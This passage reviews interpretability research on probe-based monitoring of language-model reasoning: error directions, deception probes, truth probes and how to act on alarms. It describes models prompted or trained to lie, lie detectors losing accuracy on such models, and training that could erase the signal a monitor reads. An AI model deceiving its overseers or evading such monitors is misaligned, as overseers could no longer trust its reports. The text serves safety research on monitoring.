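A short, informal research sprint on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, found an error signal that the model seems to use. The researcher cut reasoning traces about halfway through and changed the last number to create a mistake. A filter kept only the pairs in which the mistake clearly changed the scores of tokens such as "Wait" and "But", leaving about 21,000 of roughly 49,000 pairs. The researcher computed the error direction as the difference between the average hidden states of the original and altered traces at layer 20.

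Patching only the part of the state along this direction reproduced most of the change in those scores. When the researcher held the value along this direction high, the model began correcting itself where there was no mistake. When the researcher held it low, the model continued without correcting mistakes, including the claim that Tokyo is the capital of France.

The direction points partly towards words like "Wait", but most of its effect passed through later layers instead of acting on the output directly, which suggests that it did more than make the model write such words. It also sometimes responded strongly to a mistake that the model never corrected. However, the filter favours this result because it kept the cases in which the model was already inclined to react. The researcher didn't measure how often the direction misses mistakes or responds where there are none.

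This finding contradicts Yuan and colleagues less directly than it may seem, because they tried to raise accuracy, whereas the sprint changed whether the model corrects itself. The sprint's direction also responds only after the mistake is in the text, so it gives no advance warning.

*Caught and Corrected* (jaredglover) describes a single direction that can be used both to detect deception and to reduce it. The direction separated deceptive from honest responses with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97 in four models, and steering along it made models more truthful even when their prompts ordered them to keep lying. The steering result may not carry over to reasoning failures, because a model that lies may already have the right answer, while a model that reasons incorrectly may have no right answer for steering to bring out.

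Sadeghi and Becker's experiments on factual questions only partly fit this explanation. Steering towards "I don't know" raised the share of such replies by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answers varied, and by 2 to 5 points where it kept giving the same wrong answer. It rarely corrected a mistake, even on questions the model had answered correctly in another attempt, so making a model more cautious seems easier than making it correct.

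### A signal that accompanies the answer

A probe's output can closely track a model's answers even when those answers depend mostly on something other than the signal the probe reads. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. In that role, the models accepted as true 41 to 89 per cent of the falsehoods that were widely believed at the time, compared with 3 to 6 per cent without the role. The outputs of probes trained to detect truth shifted in the same direction, as if the models' beliefs had changed.

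Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0 to 13 per cent, when it should have removed most of the effect if the answers depended on those directions. For example, if the persona raised acceptance of falsehoods from 5 to 65 per cent, a 13 per cent reduction would shrink that 60-point effect to about 52 points. Another probe, at the position where the model gives its answer, correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1 to 18 per cent of the effect.

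Ghosh is less sure of the mechanism than of the effect. Ghosh tested only linear probes, so the model might use a nonlinear representation of truth that survives the removal. But the results show that even a correlation above 0.9 is poor evidence that an answer depends on what a probe detects.

### Choosing among attempts

For monitoring, the more practical question is what to do after an alarm. Stopping a model early can save tokens, as Boppana and colleagues found, but correcting a failing attempt is harder.

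Yuan and colleagues generated up to 12 attempts per problem and kept the one that the probe rated least likely to be wrong. With 12 attempts, the results were:

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56% | 72% |
| Lowest probe score | 62% | 70% |
| Majority vote | 75% | 75% |
| Perfect choice | 88% | 91% |

The choice here is always between attempts at the same problem, so the relevant measure is the probe's within-problem AUROC, which was only about 0.65 for the smaller model. The pooled AUROC of 0.953 is nearly irrelevant. Majority voting uses all 12 answers and needs no probe, so it is a strong baseline for any method that already generates them.

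### Retrying after an alarm

Yuan and colleagues also asked the models to review and revise their answers. Revising every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points in both models. Using the probe to choose between the original and revised answers avoided this loss but did not raise accuracy above that of the original answers. To simulate a perfect detector, they also had the models revise only the answers known to be wrong, and accuracy rose by just 1 point.

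That last result puts the blame on the revision step, since no probe could have done better than a perfect detector. The benefit of acting on alarms depends on four rates:

net gain = failures × detection rate × repair rate − successes × false-alarm rate × damage rate

where "failures" and "successes" are shares of all attempts. The smaller model began with 60 per cent of its answers right. Gaining 1 point from revising only the wrong answers means that revision repaired 1 in 40 of them. Losing 3 points overall means that it also spoiled about 4 of every 60 right answers. A probe that detected 80 per cent of failures with false alarms on 10 per cent of successes would therefore gain

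0.4 × 0.8 × 1/40 − 0.6 × 0.1 × 4/60 = 0.004

or 0.4 percentage points. Even a much better probe would barely improve on this without a better way to repair the answers. Subhnil and colleagues' classification suggests one reason, since more than half of the wrong traces in their models were capability gaps, which further attempts would seldom fix.

Goel and colleagues compared three responses to an alarm on their arithmetic chains with planted errors:

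- *Reprompting* adds an instruction to check the earlier work.
- *Replacing the prior step* has the model redo the step before the alarm and continue from the new result.
- *Branching* samples several versions of the next step, normally four, and keeps the one with the lowest probe score.

On 65 problems with Qwen2.5-3B, the responses changed these numbers of final answers:

| Response | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken |
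|---|---|---|
| Reprompting | 0 | 0 |
| Replacing the prior step | 21 | 16 |
| Branching | 4 | 1 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, branching corrected 4 wrong answers and spoiled no right ones. Goel and colleagues favour branching because it spoils so few right answers, but on Qwen, replacing the prior step had a larger net gain (5 answers, compared with 3 for branching). The better method depends on how much worse it is to spoil a right answer than to leave a wrong one uncorrected.

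These counts are too small to support a firm conclusion. If branching were as likely to harm an answer as to improve it, all four changes on Llama would still be improvements one time in 16. The probe also flagged 96 to 100 per cent of the traces with errors, so the test hardly depended on how well it could identify when to intervene. Testing whether the probe's choice of branch helped would require a comparison with branches chosen at random. Branching also made generation take roughly ten times as much computation.

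The best response may depend on the type of error. Replacing the prior step rescued seven answers and broke one when the planted error was a wrong unit, but rescued two and broke four when the error was a wrong percentage base. Each type had only 9 to 16 examples. A monitor would also need to identify the type of error before it could choose a response.

Replacing the prior step also reduced the share of traces the probe flagged to between 32 and 39 per cent, without a matching gain in the models' accuracy. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the probed direction is not necessarily the immediate cause of the wrong answers. But their models solved only 23 to 31 per cent of the problems even without a planted error, so removing the error couldn't have led them to solve most of the rest, whatever role the signal played.

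### Whether a warning needs a signal that the model uses

A probe can predict a failure from a signal that the model never uses, as long as the signal reliably accompanies failure. Similarly, a falling barometer can predict a storm without causing it.

The weakness of this argument is the word "reliably". Suppose a model often loses track of its work on long problems, and a probe predicts failure by detecting that a problem is long. Developers then train the model to keep better track, and most of its remaining failures come from misreading short questions. The probe will still flag long problems and miss most of the new failures. A probe that detected when the model loses track would avoid those false alarms, because the model no longer does so. It would still miss the misread questions. A signal that is part of the cause of one kind of failure is more robust than one that only correlates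 with it, but it doesn't cover failures that arise in other ways.

Lie detectors can become much less accurate when conditions change. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four detectors, including two activation probes. On 31 models prompted to lie, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. On 13 models trained to lie, both probes and a detector based on token probabilities did much worse. The fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning, remained fairly accurate, partly because the researchers had used the written reasoning to verify what the models believed. They didn't test whether the models used the signals that the probes detected, so the study doesn't show that unused signals are less reliable than used ones when conditions change.

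Whether the model uses the signal probably matters most if developers train the model to lower its probe score. Training could remove an unused signal without changing how often the model fails, so the probe would no longer detect those failures. Removing a signal that contributes to failure is more likely to change the model's behaviour, although training could also move the signal to a direction that the probe doesn't read. In either case, developers would need to test the probe again on new, independently labelled failures before treating a low score as evidence that the model is reasoning correctly.
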